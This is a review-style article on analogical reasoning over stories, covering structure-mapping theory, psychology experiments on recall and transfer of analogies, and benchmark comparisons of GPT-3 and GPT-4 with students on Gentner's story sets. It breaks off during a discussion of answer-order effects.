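# Analogical reasoning over narratives as a test of abstraction in language models

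## What it means for two stories to be analogous

Analogical reasoning is the ability to notice that two situations share a pattern of relations and to use one to understand the other. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Psychologists have studied this ability with short stories since about 1980, and researchers have given similar tasks to language models since 2022. They want to know whether a person or a model is capable of abstraction, which here means representing a story by its general pattern and leaving out the particulars that do not affect that pattern. The stories, or narratives, describe connected events and are usually one to thirty sentences long.

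Three invented stories give an idea of the task.

- A clerk works late for months on her firm's reports. Her work impresses the firm, which promotes her.
- A gardener tends a bare vine for years. His care finally tells, and the vine bears fruit.
- A clerk works late for months on her firm's reports. The firm sees the overtime bill and dismisses her.

If the story of the promoted clerk is the query, meaning the story to be matched, then the clerk corresponds to the gardener, her reports to the vine, her late evenings to the years of tending, and her promotion to the harvest. The connections between these parts correspond too, since in both stories someone works for a long time with nothing to show for it and the work then brings a reward. The gardener's story has nothing like the firm, which decides to promote the clerk, and the clerk works for months rather than years, but neither difference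 changes this pattern.

The dismissed clerk has the same job, reports, evenings and employer, and her story opens with the same words, so it looks at first like a much better match. The two stories diverge in the second sentence, where the other character is promoted and the clerk is dismissed. Her work still brings about the ending, but the ending is a loss.

### Structure-mapping theory

Gentner's (1983) *Structure-Mapping* gives the best-known account of why the gardener is the right partner. French (2002), in *The computational modeling of analogy making*, still called it the most influential work on the subject. Gentner first argued that the strength of an analogy is not determined by the number of features its two sides share. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Adding that both are often cylindrical does not strengthen the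 analogy, and showing that their shapes differ does not weaken it. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

In Gentner's theory a situation consists of objects and of statements about them, and the form of a statement decides what happens to it in an analogy. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as TIRED(clerk). A first-order relation is a statement about two or more objects, such as WORKS-ON(clerk, reports). A higher-order relation takes other statements as its arguments, and for stories the most important of these is CAUSE. In this notation the core of the promoted clerk's story is:

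- WORKS-ON(clerk, reports)
- GAINS(clerk, promotion)
- CAUSE[WORKS-ON(clerk, reports), GAINS(clerk, promotion)]

Put "gardener" for "clerk", "vine" for "reports" and "harvest" for "promotion", and all three lines are true of the garden.

In Gentner's account, a person draws an analogy by pairing the objects of a familiar situation, the base, with those of a new one, the target: b1 with t1, b2 with t2, and so on. The person carries over relations between objects where possible, so R(b1, b2) becomes R(t1, t2), but drops the objects' attributes, so A(b1) does not become A(t1). When there are more relations than the analogy needs, people prefer those connected in a system, so they carry over R′[R1(b1, b2), R2(b1, b3)] as a whole before any isolated relation. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle.

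Her example is the comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, and the two facts have the same form. Yet people carry only the first over to the nucleus and the electron. Mass is connected to attraction, distance and motion, so that a change to one changes the others. If the planet were the heavier body, for example, the sun would go round the planet. None of these relations depends on temperature. The same is true of stories. If a clerk is older than her desk and a gardener is older than his vine, their stories share a relation, but readers would not count it toward an analogy, because nothing else in either story follows from it.

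*Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) sets out two further constraints, which explain why the dismissed clerk's story is a poor analogy. The first, one-to-one mapping, requires that each item on one side have at most one partner on the other, so the firm can go without a partner in the garden. The second, parallel connectivity, requires that if two statements correspond, their arguments must correspond as well. The dismissed clerk's story contains CAUSE[WORKS-ON(clerk, reports), LOSES(clerk, job)]. The two WORKS-ON statements match, but GAINS and LOSES do not, so the two CAUSE statements cannot match either. The stories then share only some attributes and one relation, with nothing connecting them. Forbus and his co-authors had a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), that makes such comparisons mechanically. It pairs statements, discards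 inconsistent pairings, combines the rest into a few overall mappings and scores each one, with a bonus for deep, connected structure.

How well two stories match depends heavily on how they are written down. If the notation had HAS-CONSEQUENCE in place of both GAINS and LOSES, the two clerks would match perfectly. If it had PROMOTES for the firm and BEARS for the vine, the clerk and the gardener would hardly match at all. Gentner intended the notation to capture how people construe a situation, and Forbus and colleagues accepted that the result of a comparison depends crucially on it. But the theory doesn't explain how to get from a paragraph of English to the right construal. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, try to fill that gap by having a language model rewrite the stories. In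 one of them, Johnny has too many projects and works as hard as possible. The event "Johnny's boss offered a raise" becomes "work reward" at one level of description and "gain" at another, where a raise and a crop of grapes are the same kind of thing.

The central point of Gentner's theory has held up well. In an early study that Gentner described, people wrote down what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them, and they mainly described relations. Her 2025 survey reports general agreement that people match relations of the same kind and pair objects by the roles they play. Psychologists still disagree about causal analogies, which matters for stories. Some hold that analogies about causes need different mental processes from analogies about shapes or numbers, because causal knowledge lets a person predict whether an outcome will occur. Gentner's side replies that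 people draw inferences in the same way in all these cases.

### The grid of surface and structure

Surface similarity is overlap in characters, places, objects, actions or wording. Structural similarity is overlap in how events are connected, especially in what causes what. A second story can have one, the other, both or neither of these similarities to the story of the promoted clerk, which gives four kinds of pair. The examples are also invented.

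| | Same structure as the query story | Different structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Much surface similarity** | Near analogy: a bookkeeper stays late for months over the firm's accounts, and the firm makes him a manager | Near distractor: the dismissed clerk |
| **Little surface similarity** | Far analogy: the gardener and the vine | Far distractor: a sailor loses his hat in a gale and buys another in port |

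A distractor is a candidate story that is not analogous to the query story. Gentner's (1983) terms are literal similarity for a near analogy, analogy proper for a far one, mere appearance for a near distractor and anomaly for a far one. Gentner thought mere-appearance matches could be appealing but explained very little, and discussed them for only a paragraph. They have since become the most important of the four types in testing language models. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds of analogy against both kinds of distractor.

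The table makes the boundaries between its cells look sharper than they are. Gentner described analogy and literal similarity as lying on a continuum, with a comparison moving towards literal similarity as more of the objects' attributes match. A story about a librarian who spends months on a catalogue and wins a prize would fall somewhere between the bookkeeper's story and the gardener's, and anyone who builds a test has to decide where to draw the line.

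### From remembering a case to learning a rule

Judging that two stories match is only one part of reasoning by analogy. French, following an earlier review by Hall, lists four processes: recognising a source that might help, working out the mapping, transferring information to the new case, and learning from the outcome. He gives an example from his own life. In 1973 he walked into a European bathroom for the first time and thought of American bathrooms. He matched the sink to a sink, the towel rack to a towel rack, and the bathtub to a bathtub of rather different shape. The remaining object was made of porcelain and had a drain and two faucets. French inferred that it must be the toilet and acted on the inference, but it was a bidet.

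In the garden example, the first step is retrieval, the recall of a past case from memory. In his third fruitless year, the gardener thinks of a friend, the promoted clerk. He then maps her story onto his own, as above. His story has no ending yet, so he infers from hers that his care will bring a harvest. Gentner calls this a candidate inference. It may be false, since the vine could be dead, so a careful reasoner checks it against other facts about the vine. Finally, the gardener may form a general schema, such as "patient work pays off in the end", that mentions neither the clerk nor the vine. He can then apply it to a third case without going back to either story. Using a solution or rule from one domain to solve a problem in another is called transfer.

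The most common test in this field is a forced choice, in which a person or model reads a query story and two candidates and picks the analogous one. This tests mapping and the ability to judge which mapping is better. It does not test retrieval, the step at which memory experiments have found that people most often fail, because the analogous story is already provided. It does not require inference either, since all the stories are complete. The person or model might form a schema while choosing, but could also compare the stories part by part without forming one.

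### Why stories, and why the far analogy

Psychologists and computer scientists both first studied analogy with sets of four terms, such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ___". According to French, Reitman's Argus, probably the first computer model of analogy, had to complete "bear is to pig as chair is to ___" from four options. These items are quick to write and easy to mark. In the terms of structure-mapping theory, however, each side contains a single relation, with no higher-order relation or connected system, so the preference for connected systems cannot apply.

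Word-pair analogies can also be solved by shortcuts. Programs that represent each word as a list of numbers can solve many of them by arithmetic, because the numbers for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same way as those for "man" and "woman". A language model may do well on word pairs because the answers were in its training text. Gentner describes this objection as central to the dispute over whether such models reason by analogy at all.

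A story has several events linked by time and cause, and a second story can share that structure or lack it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) calls narrative a rigorous testbed because the reader has to combine causes, times and themes across a stretch of text. The difficulty is that readers must work out for themselves which relations matter, so two sensible people can disagree about the point of a story and therefore about which other stories match it.

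Researchers care most about the choice between a far analogy and a near distractor. A chooser that always picks the candidate with more surface similarity to the query story is right whenever the analogy is near and the distractor is far, wrong whenever the analogy is far and the distractor is near, and can only guess when both are equally near or equally far. On a test with equal numbers of all four pairings, it would score 50% overall, the same as guessing. Only when a far analogy is paired with a near distractor do surface and structure favor different candidates, so anyone who reliably gets this pairing right must be using something other than surface overlap. Because the particulars of the far analogy are all different, they are most likely using the general pattern, so researchers take success as a sign of abstraction.

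Choosing the right story is only a sign that a reader or model has understood the analogy, and a badly written distractor can make that sign unreliable. The promoted clerk and the gardener both end happily and the dismissed clerk does not, so a reader or model that matched the mood of the last sentence would pick the gardener without understanding what caused what. A better distractor would be a clerk who works late for months on her firm's reports and then wins the lottery. Her story matches the promoted clerk's in its surface details and happy ending, but her work does not cause her reward.

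### Analogy as the core of cognition

Some of the interest in these tests comes from a larger claim by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In a 2001 essay in *Presidential Lectures*, he argued that analogy is very nearly the whole of thought, rather than a special variety of reasoning. In his view, every concept is a bundle of analogies, and thinking is moving from one bundle to the next through further analogies. His example is the word "shadow", which covers the dark patch behind an object, the dry land behind a mountain range (a "rain shadow"), the bare grass under a tree after snow, and the position of a young swimmer whose mother was an Olympian. Proverbs label situations in the same way. When someone sees a hypocrite complain about hypocrisy, "the pot calling the kettle black" comes to mind unprompted.

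Hofstadter conceded that the view might be overambitious and even somewhat wrong. It is hard to say what evidence would show that it is wrong, because in the essay even seeing a duck as a duck is an analogy, between the bird and a category in memory. If every act of recognition is an analogy, no example of thinking could be a counterexample. Forbus and colleagues made a related complaint about the claim by Hofstadter's group that analogy is a form of high-level perception. They found it an attractive metaphor but "too vague to be useful as a technical proposal".

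Evidence could contradict narrower versions of this claim. For example, if analogy drives thought from moment to moment, people should constantly recall structurally similar cases, however different the surface details. Hofstadter describes failing to find an anagram of a colleague's surname and suddenly remembering how he had waited in vain at the end of a Danish pier some fifteen years before. In both cases he had been betting on a romantic long shot. Laboratory studies have mostly found such recall to be rare, though Hofstadter and others object that the tasks are artificial.

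Hofstadter's group also held that mapping one situation onto another cannot be separated, even in principle, from perceiving them. SME is evidence against this, because it works from finished descriptions and still ranks analogies in the order that people do. The evidence is limited, though, since people often wrote those descriptions, and choosing what to put in them may be the harder part of the task.

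The clearest counterexample to the claim would be a person or machine that thinks well across many subjects but cannot see far analogies. A single such case would not refute the more modest claim in Gentner and Smith (2013) that analogical ability is "a core mechanism of human cognition", because that claim allows for thinking that involves no analogy.

### Reading the scores

Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would produce, which is 50% with two candidates and 25% with four. A score below chance can also be informative. The surface-matching chooser, for example, gets every far analogy wrong, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. Scores on small tests are less reliable. A pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points on 100 two-choice questions and about 11 on 20, so 65% on 20 questions is weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing. Many of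 the psychologists' sets contain only a few dozen stories.

When several candidates in a large set are correct, researchers often ask for a ranking and score it by mean average precision (MAP). They compute the precision at each correct item, which is the share of items up to that rank that are correct, and average these values. If a query story has two analogous partners and a model ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. MAP is the mean of the average precision over all the query stories.

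McGovern and colleagues adopted mean average precision (MAP) as their main measure after finding in preliminary trials that the usual task of choosing between two stories was trivially easy. Each of their query stories has several correct partners and several distractors, and the model has to rank them all.

Unlike accuracy, MAP has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how many stories are in the pool and how many of them are correct. A random ordering averages about 0.18 with one correct story among twenty and about 0.35 with five among twenty, but 0.75 with one correct story out of two. The same MAP can therefore be well above chance in one study and no better than chance in another.

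## How people use analogous stories

Chance is the low baseline for a test of analogy, and human performance is the other. Psychologists have measured human performance since 1980, mostly with undergraduates. Their results differ greatly depending on whether people know that an earlier story is relevant or have to think of it unprompted.

### The general and the fortress

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) uses a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumor on which the doctor cannot operate. A strong ray would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue it passes through, while a weak ray would harm neither. A good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Duncker had reported that only 2 of 42 people found this solution, both with prompting.

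Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that a small group can pass safely and a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to win, so he splits it into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays, the fortress to the tumor, and the general's solution to the doctor's. The story is a far analogy because the two situations share almost no details.

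In the first experiment, all ten students who read this story found the converging-rays solution, while none of the ten who read no story did. The experimenters had told the readers to use the story as a hint and reminded three of them to go back to it. Other students read versions in which the general solved his problem differently. When he found one road without mines, 70% of the readers proposed sending the rays down an open passage such as the esophagus, compared with 20% of everyone else. This suggests that each story led its readers to a particular kind of solution rather than just making them more inventive.

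A larger experiment used printed booklets so that experimenters could not influence the participants. Of 47 students who read the fortress story and were given a hint to use it, 76% gave a complete or partial version of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of 50 students who read no story. A third group read about a general who must stage a parade for a dictator. This story has the same country, roads and solution, and describes the solution in nearly the same words, but the general divides his army because one column on one road would not impress the whole country. Only 49% of these readers found the converging-rays solution. Both stories contained the solution, but people used it more often when the story's problem also matched the doctor's.

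The stories also had the drawback of making some other solutions less common. Without a story, 28% of the students suggested protecting the healthy tissue in some way, for example by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who read the fortress story.

All these students knew that the story might help. Gick and Holyoak next tested whether students would use it without being told. Students memorized three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, in what they thought was a recall test, and then tried to solve the tumor problem. Twelve of them read an extra sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 solved the problem. Of the 15 who did not get that sentence, 3 gave a complete or partial solution, and probably only one had used the story to find it. The two groups had remembered the story about equally well, recalling about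 32 and 34 of its 43 component ideas, but most students without the hint did not think to apply it to the tumor.

| What the students had | Found the converging rays, fully or in part |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story memorized among two others, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story memorized alone, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| Fortress story on the page, with a hint | 76% of 47 |
| Fortress story memorized among two others, with a hint | 92% of 12 |

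Some of these groups are very small, so the differences between neighboring rows mean little. The difference between 20% and 92% is too large to be luck. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found the same advantage for a hint. Starting on the tumor problem before reading the story, as someone might who finds a clue while stuck, did not help. Of 20 students who did this, 35% found the solution straight after the story, about the same as among those who read the story first.

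The analogy might have been harder to notice because the general is protecting his own army, which corresponds to the rays, whereas the doctor is protecting the tissue around the target. The psychologist Mark Keane corrected this mismatch in a later version and got much the same results. He also found that people recalled a story about a surgeon far more often than the one about the general, but could apply either equally well once they had it in mind.

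### What a second story adds

If the difficulty is that people store the fortress story as a story about fortresses, storing something more general might help. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to get people to do this with a single story, by asking them to summarize it or by adding a statement or diagram of the underlying principle. None of these methods helped much.

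They then gave people two stories with converging solutions, the second about putting out a fire, and asked how the stories were alike. Many people came up with a schema by themselves, something like "if one large force would do damage, use many small ones from different sides". People who wrote better schemas were more likely to solve the tumor problem. The statement and the diagram, which had not helped with one story, now helped too.

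A reader with only the fortress story cannot tell whether details such as the mines or the general's rank matter. Two stories with different details share little except the general pattern, and a reader who has put that pattern into words can look for it in a medical problem. The same statement of the principle helped when it accompanied two stories but not when it accompanied one. Differences in students' ability would not explain this result, though they could also produce the link between good schemas and good solutions.

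Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) pointed out that a schema could help in two ways: a person might apply it directly to the new problem, or it might make the original examples easier to recall and use. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) described comparing analogous examples as the best-established way to get people to carry relations over to new cases. Solving the first problem oneself is less effective. When Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves, 22 thought of dividing the army. Only 9 of those 22 went on to divide the rays, although they could look back at their answers and knew that these might help.

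### Karla the hawk

The tumor experiments use only a few stories and test several abilities together, since a person has to recall the story, map it to the new problem and adapt the solution. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) separated recalling a story from judging how good a match it is. They wrote 20 sets of short stories, and in each set they rewrote one original several times to control what each new version shared with it.

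The best-known original story is about Karla, an old hawk. A hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at her and misses. Karla sees that he wants feathers and offers him some of hers. In gratitude, he promises never to shoot at a hawk again, and he goes off and shoots deer instead.

Gentner and her co-authors distinguished three layers in such a story, which are the objects (a hawk, a hunter), the events (an attack, a gift, a promise) and the causal plot that connects the events. The four main rewritings all keep the events but differ in whether they also keep the objects, the plot, both or neither. The researchers used synonyms wherever they could so that repeated words would not reveal the match. No version has a counterpart to the original's last sentence, which is about the deer, so a person who wrote down "deer" must have remembered it rather than reconstructed it from the new story.

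| Version | What happens | Recalled the original | Soundness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near analogy (objects, events, plot) | An eagle gives tail feathers to a sportsman who has shot at her and missed, and he promises to leave eagles alone | 56% | 4.41 |
| Far analogy (events, plot) | A country whose neighbor has attacked it and missed offers to sell the neighbor its computers, and the neighbor promises peace | 12% | 4.16 |
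| Near distractor (objects, events) | An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, and he later kills her with a bolt that carries them | 53% | 2.70 |
| Events only | A country sells its neighbor a computer in return for a promise of peace, and the neighbor later attacks with missiles that the computer guides | 9% | 2.58 |

The events-only version is not quite a far distractor, because it still contains an attack, a gift or sale, and a promise.

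To measure recall, the experimenters had 36 students read the 20 originals and 12 other stories. A week later, the students read one new version from each set and wrote down any earlier story it brought to mind. Judges who did not know which version a student had seen decided whether the student had recalled the original. Other students saw the pairs side by side and rated the soundness of each match, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other.

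Recall and soundness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.008 across the 80 pairs. Shared objects raised recall from about a tenth to over a half, while a shared plot made no significant difference. As structure-mapping theory predicts, people gave high soundness ratings to pairs that shared a plot and low ratings to pairs that did not. People would have judged half of the stories they were most often reminded of to be poor matches.

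Overall similarity does not explain why the near distractors reminded people of the original story more often than the far analogies did, even though a hawk is more like an eagle than a country. When Gentner and colleagues asked a separate group to rate overall similarity, the far analogies averaged 4.09 and the near distractors only 3.40. The near distractors might still have benefited from shared structure if birds and hunters call up a typical plot. To test this, the experimenters wrote versions that kept the objects but dropped even the events, for example replacing two small countries at war with two weak nations competing for tourists. These versions brought back the original 17% of the time, against 7% for the far analogies in the same experiment.

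To check whether students had taken in the plots and still remembered them, the experimenters asked 14 students, again after a week, to choose which of two new stories better matched one they had read. Given the near analogy and the near distractor, the students picked the near analogy 82% of the time, so they must have remembered something of the plot. Another 13 students, also after a week, chose between the far analogy and the events-only version and were right 55% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Neither of these options had a familiar character, such as a hawk, to remind them of the original story.

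The size of the gap varies more than its direction. In the first of these experiments, 30 MIT students recalled 44% of the original stories when cued with far analogies and 25% when cued with events-only versions, so a shared plot helped in that group. They recalled 78% when cued with near distractors.

The same paper presents a computer model of how such a gap could arise, called MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"). Its first stage ignores structure and counts how often each predicate occurs in a story. It scores each stored story by multiplying its counts by those of the new story and adding the products, then keeps the best match and any story scoring within 10% of it. As a simplified example, suppose Karla's story has one each of HAWK, FEATHERS, ATTACK, GIVE and PROMISE, and two of CAUSE. A near distractor with the same counts in a different arrangement scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1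 + 1 + 4 = 9. A far analogy that lacks only HAWK and FEATHERS scores 7 and misses the cutoff of 8.1. The second stage uses the Structure-Mapping Engine to compare structure, but only for the stories that passed the first stage. It therefore never considers the far analogy, even though that story's structure is the better match.

People translated nine of the story sets into the program's notation, and MAC/FAC then retrieved the four kinds of version in the same order as the students had. This makes the explanation plausible, but a first stage that used structure and weighted objects heavily might well produce the same order.

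### When children act out a story

Surface similarity can also mislead people in mapping, when both stories are available to them. Gentner and Toupin (1985), in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, studied this with children aged five to seven and eight to ten. Each child saw a story acted out with toy characters, then had to act it out again with new ones. According to Gentner (1995), the new characters sometimes resembled the ones they replaced and sometimes did not. In the hardest condition, called cross-mapping, a new character resembled one from the first story but had to play a different part. For example, if the first story was about a seal and a dog, a similar-looking seal might now have to play the dog's part.

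Children of both ages did worse as the resemblance became less helpful, and worst when it was misleading. Some children had heard a version of the story that explained why the events happened. This made little difference to the younger group, but the older children who heard it could act out the story accurately with any cast, including the misleading one. They seem to have used the causes to work out who had to do what next, which is how Gentner's preference for connected systems of relations should help.

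Gentner and Rattermann (1991) describe this as part of a wider change they call the relational shift, in which young children attend to what objects are like and older children attend increasingly to the relations between them. Any test of analogy is therefore harder when the stories resemble each other in misleading ways than when they don't resemble each other at all.

### Do people really retrieve by surface?

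The claim that far analogies come to mind only a tenth of the time may seem implausible to anyone who has noticed that a situation resembles a past one. Several psychologists also dispute it, and the debate continues.

One early doubt about Gentner's recall experiments was that only one stored story was related to each new one, so students did not have to choose between a story with matching objects and a story with a matching plot. Wharton, Holyoak and colleagues (1991), in *Retrieval Competition in Memory for Analogies*, used a competition design, in which both are in memory at once. People read very short texts and were later given single sentences as reminders. The group extended the work to stories in 1992 and published its fullest account in 1994. They found that analogy does affect what people recall, especially when several stored texts have similar content and only one has a matching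 structure. By their account, content determines which memories are candidates for recall, and structure helps determine which of them is recalled. Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) still reported no consensus on whether memory is sensitive to remote analogies.

In 2020, Lucas Raynal and colleagues argued that the Karla stories had inflated recall of near distractors because those distractors shared some structure with the cue. In both Karla's story and its near distractor, a bird makes a deal with a hunter to save her life, and only the outcome differs. The researchers wrote new stories in which the near distractor shared objects with the cue but no structure. When this distractor competed with a far analogy, people recalled the far analogy more often.

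Trench, Tavernini and colleagues re-examined that result in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*. They found that people recalled far analogies more often than near distractors that shared only objects with the cue, but less often than near distractors that shared objects and some isolated relations. In one pair of the second kind, for example, both stories involve someone who has to pay for repairs with little money. Raynal's group replied that such shared relations are themselves a form of structural similarity.

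Much of the disagreement between Gentner and Raynal is about which similarities count as surface similarities. Gentner treats an attack or a gift as a first-order relation, and considers stories analogous when they share the causal plot that connects such events. Raynal considers a near distractor already partly analogous if it shares a recognizable situation with the cue, such as a bargain for one's life. Stories that share only their objects most cleanly separate the effect of shared objects from that of shared structure, but they are unusual, because in ordinary life events that involve the same things tend to have some relations in common too.

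#### Video clips

*The role of surface and structural similarities in the retrieval of realistic perceptual events* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2024) studied the competition between surface and structural similarities using film instead of text. At a university library in Paris, 129 students watched six clips of about half a minute each, worked on something else for five minutes, and then watched a seventh. They then said whether it reminded them of an earlier clip and, if so, which one.

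In one version of the seventh clip, a guest at a birthday party finds a hair on her slice of cake, gives the slice to someone else and takes the last clean one. One earlier clip showed a couple blowing out the candles on an anniversary cake. Another showed a student who notices that his chair wobbles, offers it to a newcomer and takes the last good chair. Of the 113 students who named a single clip, 72% named the chair clip, 19% named the anniversary clip and the rest named an unrelated clip.

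The cake might have been too weak a cue to remind students of the anniversary clip. To test this, the researchers replaced the chair clip with one that had the same actors and classroom but no trick with a chair. Of the 42 students in this experiment who named one clip, 88% named the anniversary, so the surface resemblance was strong enough to bring a clip to mind when nothing competed with it. A final experiment used nine stored clips instead of six, to make it harder to go through them one by one. Of those who named a single clip, 82% chose the far analogy and 10% chose the near distractor.

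These results show that people can be reminded by structure despite a strong surface match, but they show less about how often this happens in ordinary life. The students all knew that they were looking for a link to an earlier clip, and they had at most nine clips to remember for five minutes, whereas Gentner's had 32 stories to remember for a week. The study also used only two underlying patterns, selfishly passing on a defective item and generously giving up the last one. Everyone knows both patterns, and Raynal's group thinks that this matters most. In their view, people did badly on the tumor problem because they had no ready-made idea of converging forces with which to store the general's story, not because memory relies on surface similarity.

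#### People's own memories

Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the "retrieval gap"*, tested this idea on memories that people had formed before the experiment. They based the cues on everyday categories, such as making up an excuse, giving up on a resolution and pretending to like a gift. They call these categories schema-governed because each is defined by a pattern of relations, not by particular objects. Students in Geneva read five one-sentence anecdotes and reported up to three memories for each.

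In the first experiment, the anecdotes paired each category with a typical setting, such as a disappointing gift that was a sweater or an abandoned resolution to go to the gym. The 133 students reported 502 memories, of which 319 shared both the full pattern and the setting and 59 shared the full pattern alone. This agrees with earlier work by Valeria Olguín and colleagues, who also found that near analogies come to mind far more often than distant ones, even for familiar categories. The experiment could not separate the effect of the pattern from that of the setting, since either could have prompted the same memories.

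The second experiment separated pattern from setting by giving the same categories unusual settings. The gift became a pen for university, and the resolution became knitting every day. The 81 students reported 311 memories, of which 211 shared the anecdote's full pattern but not its setting. Only 16 shared the setting but no part of the pattern. In a third experiment, 95 students saw only the name of the category, and 82% of their 411 memories fitted it fully. Typical settings were much more common among these than unusual ones, even though the cue mentioned no setting. For example, people remembered disliking gifts of clothes much more often than gifts of pens.

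Raynal and colleagues conclude that familiar categories let people search memory by structure, with surface details helping to settle which instance they recall. The data fit this well. An alternative is that students had more memories that matched in structure than in surface details, since a student is likely to have abandoned many resolutions and may never have knitted. Olguín and colleagues had raised the same problem of unequal supply against an earlier study, in which people devising political arguments mostly drew analogies from outside politics. Unequal supply cannot explain the whole result, since students surely have plenty of memories of pens and universities, and none of them reported one that shared only those details with the anecdote about the gift. But a one-sentence anecdote also has few surface details to distract the reader. The category is nearly explicit in a sentence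 such as "I didn't like the pen he gave me", but not in the story of Karla.

Both camps could be largely right about their own materials. People seem to recall far analogies readily when a situation fits a category they already have and competing memories share little with it besides objects, but rarely when the pattern is new, there are many stories and the delay is long. Experts are an intermediate case, since they have categories that novices lack. Laura Novick found that expert mathematicians, like novices, often first recalled problems that only looked similar, but rejected them more quickly.

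### Which human score to compare with

The human task that matches a model's forced choice between two stories is the one in which Gentner's students rated pairs side by side, and people do well at it. In each of nine story sets that the researchers compared individually, the students' average rating was higher for the far analogy than for the near distractor. The closest averages were 4.6 and 4.2, and most were at least two points apart. Individual students may still have preferred the near distractor in some sets, so these averages are not a measure of human accuracy on the forced choice. Measuring that requires giving people the same test as the model.

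A model that must find an analogous story among thousands, or think of one without prompting, faces something more like the recall task. The human figure for that task could be 7% or 82%, depending on which study's materials and which delay are used. A program that can reread every stored story is also in a different position from a student trying to remember one from the week before.

The wording of the question also matters. Asking which of two stories has the same underlying pattern gives a hint. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, 11 of 12 students solved the tumor problem when given a one-sentence hint of that kind, compared with 3 of 15 without it. A model that memorized the general's story and then solved the tumor problem 60% of the time would do far better than the students without a hint and well below those with one.

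## Testing models on the psychologists' own stories

Gentner's students rated pairs of stories side by side or chose between candidates from memory. Researchers now ask language models to choose between candidates with every story on the page, which Gentner's students did not do. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) turned her stories into this task in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and gave it to students and a model. Keith Holyoak had run the tumor experiments some forty years earlier. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2023, and two later studies reused its 18 query stories, so a lot of argument now depends on a small set.

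### GPT-3 against the students

The stories come from the second experiment of Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, including the one about Karla the hawk. Webb and colleagues compared the rewritten versions of each query story in two ways. The near comparison pairs the near analogy with the near distractor. The far comparison pairs the far analogy with the events-only version, which serves as the distractor.

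The two candidate stories in each comparison have the same characters and settings, so a model or person choosing by these features would have to guess. The materials would also have allowed a harder comparison, between a far analogy and a near distractor, but neither Webb and colleagues nor the two later studies ran it.

Fifty-four UCLA undergraduates each read 18 query stories, half with near candidates and half with far ones. For each, they said whether Story A or Story B was the better analogy, or whether both were equally good. Text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from late 2022, answered the same question about all 18 stories with both near and far candidates. It saw each pair of candidates in both orders, for a total of 72 comparisons.

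GPT-3 chose correctly in 27 of the 36 near comparisons (75%) and 24 of the 36 far ones (67%). The near result was clearly better than guessing (p = 0.0039), and the far result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.065). The counts of correct choices follow from these significance tests, which Webb and colleagues report.

The students did much better. Webb and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.37 between GPT-3 and the students. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 51 to 21, so the students' odds were about 6.6 to 1, an accuracy of 87%. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same students scored 85% on the far comparisons, which implies about 89% on the near ones. Fifteen of the 54 students made no mistakes.

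Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on analogies made of digits, letters and single words, and it matched or beat people on most of them. The students clearly beat it only on stories. The researchers then gave the same 72 comparisons to GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, through ChatGPT. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the near comparisons and got 27 of the 36 far ones right (75%), ten percentage points below the students. Webb and colleagues expected larger models to become more sensitive to causes.

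The explanations GPT-3 sometimes added are less impressive than its choices. In the far comparison for Karla's story, it correctly picked the country that sells computers to its grateful attacker, but explained that Karla and the country both offer something of value in exchange for a promise of peace. The distractor fits that description even better, because there the country sells a computer to get its neighbor to promise not to attack. In Karla's story, the hunter promises out of gratitude. In the near comparison, GPT-3 pointed to the different ending, which a reader could notice without following the causes.

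Some of the other stories can't be solved from the ending. William, a patient in a psychiatric hospital, hates room inspections because he keeps failing them. In the far analogy, Karen despises school because she does badly at it. In the distractor, she does badly because she dislikes school. In both versions she fails to graduate and misses a trip to Hawaii, and the stories differ mainly in whether her dislike of school is the cause or the result of doing badly. GPT-4 correctly chose the far analogy.

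### The order of the answers

Webb and colleagues presented the two candidate stories in both orders so that any preference for the first or second would cancel out. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at the orders separately. In Webb's data on the far comparisons, GPT-4 was right on 16 of 18 when the correct story came first and 11 of 18 when it came second.

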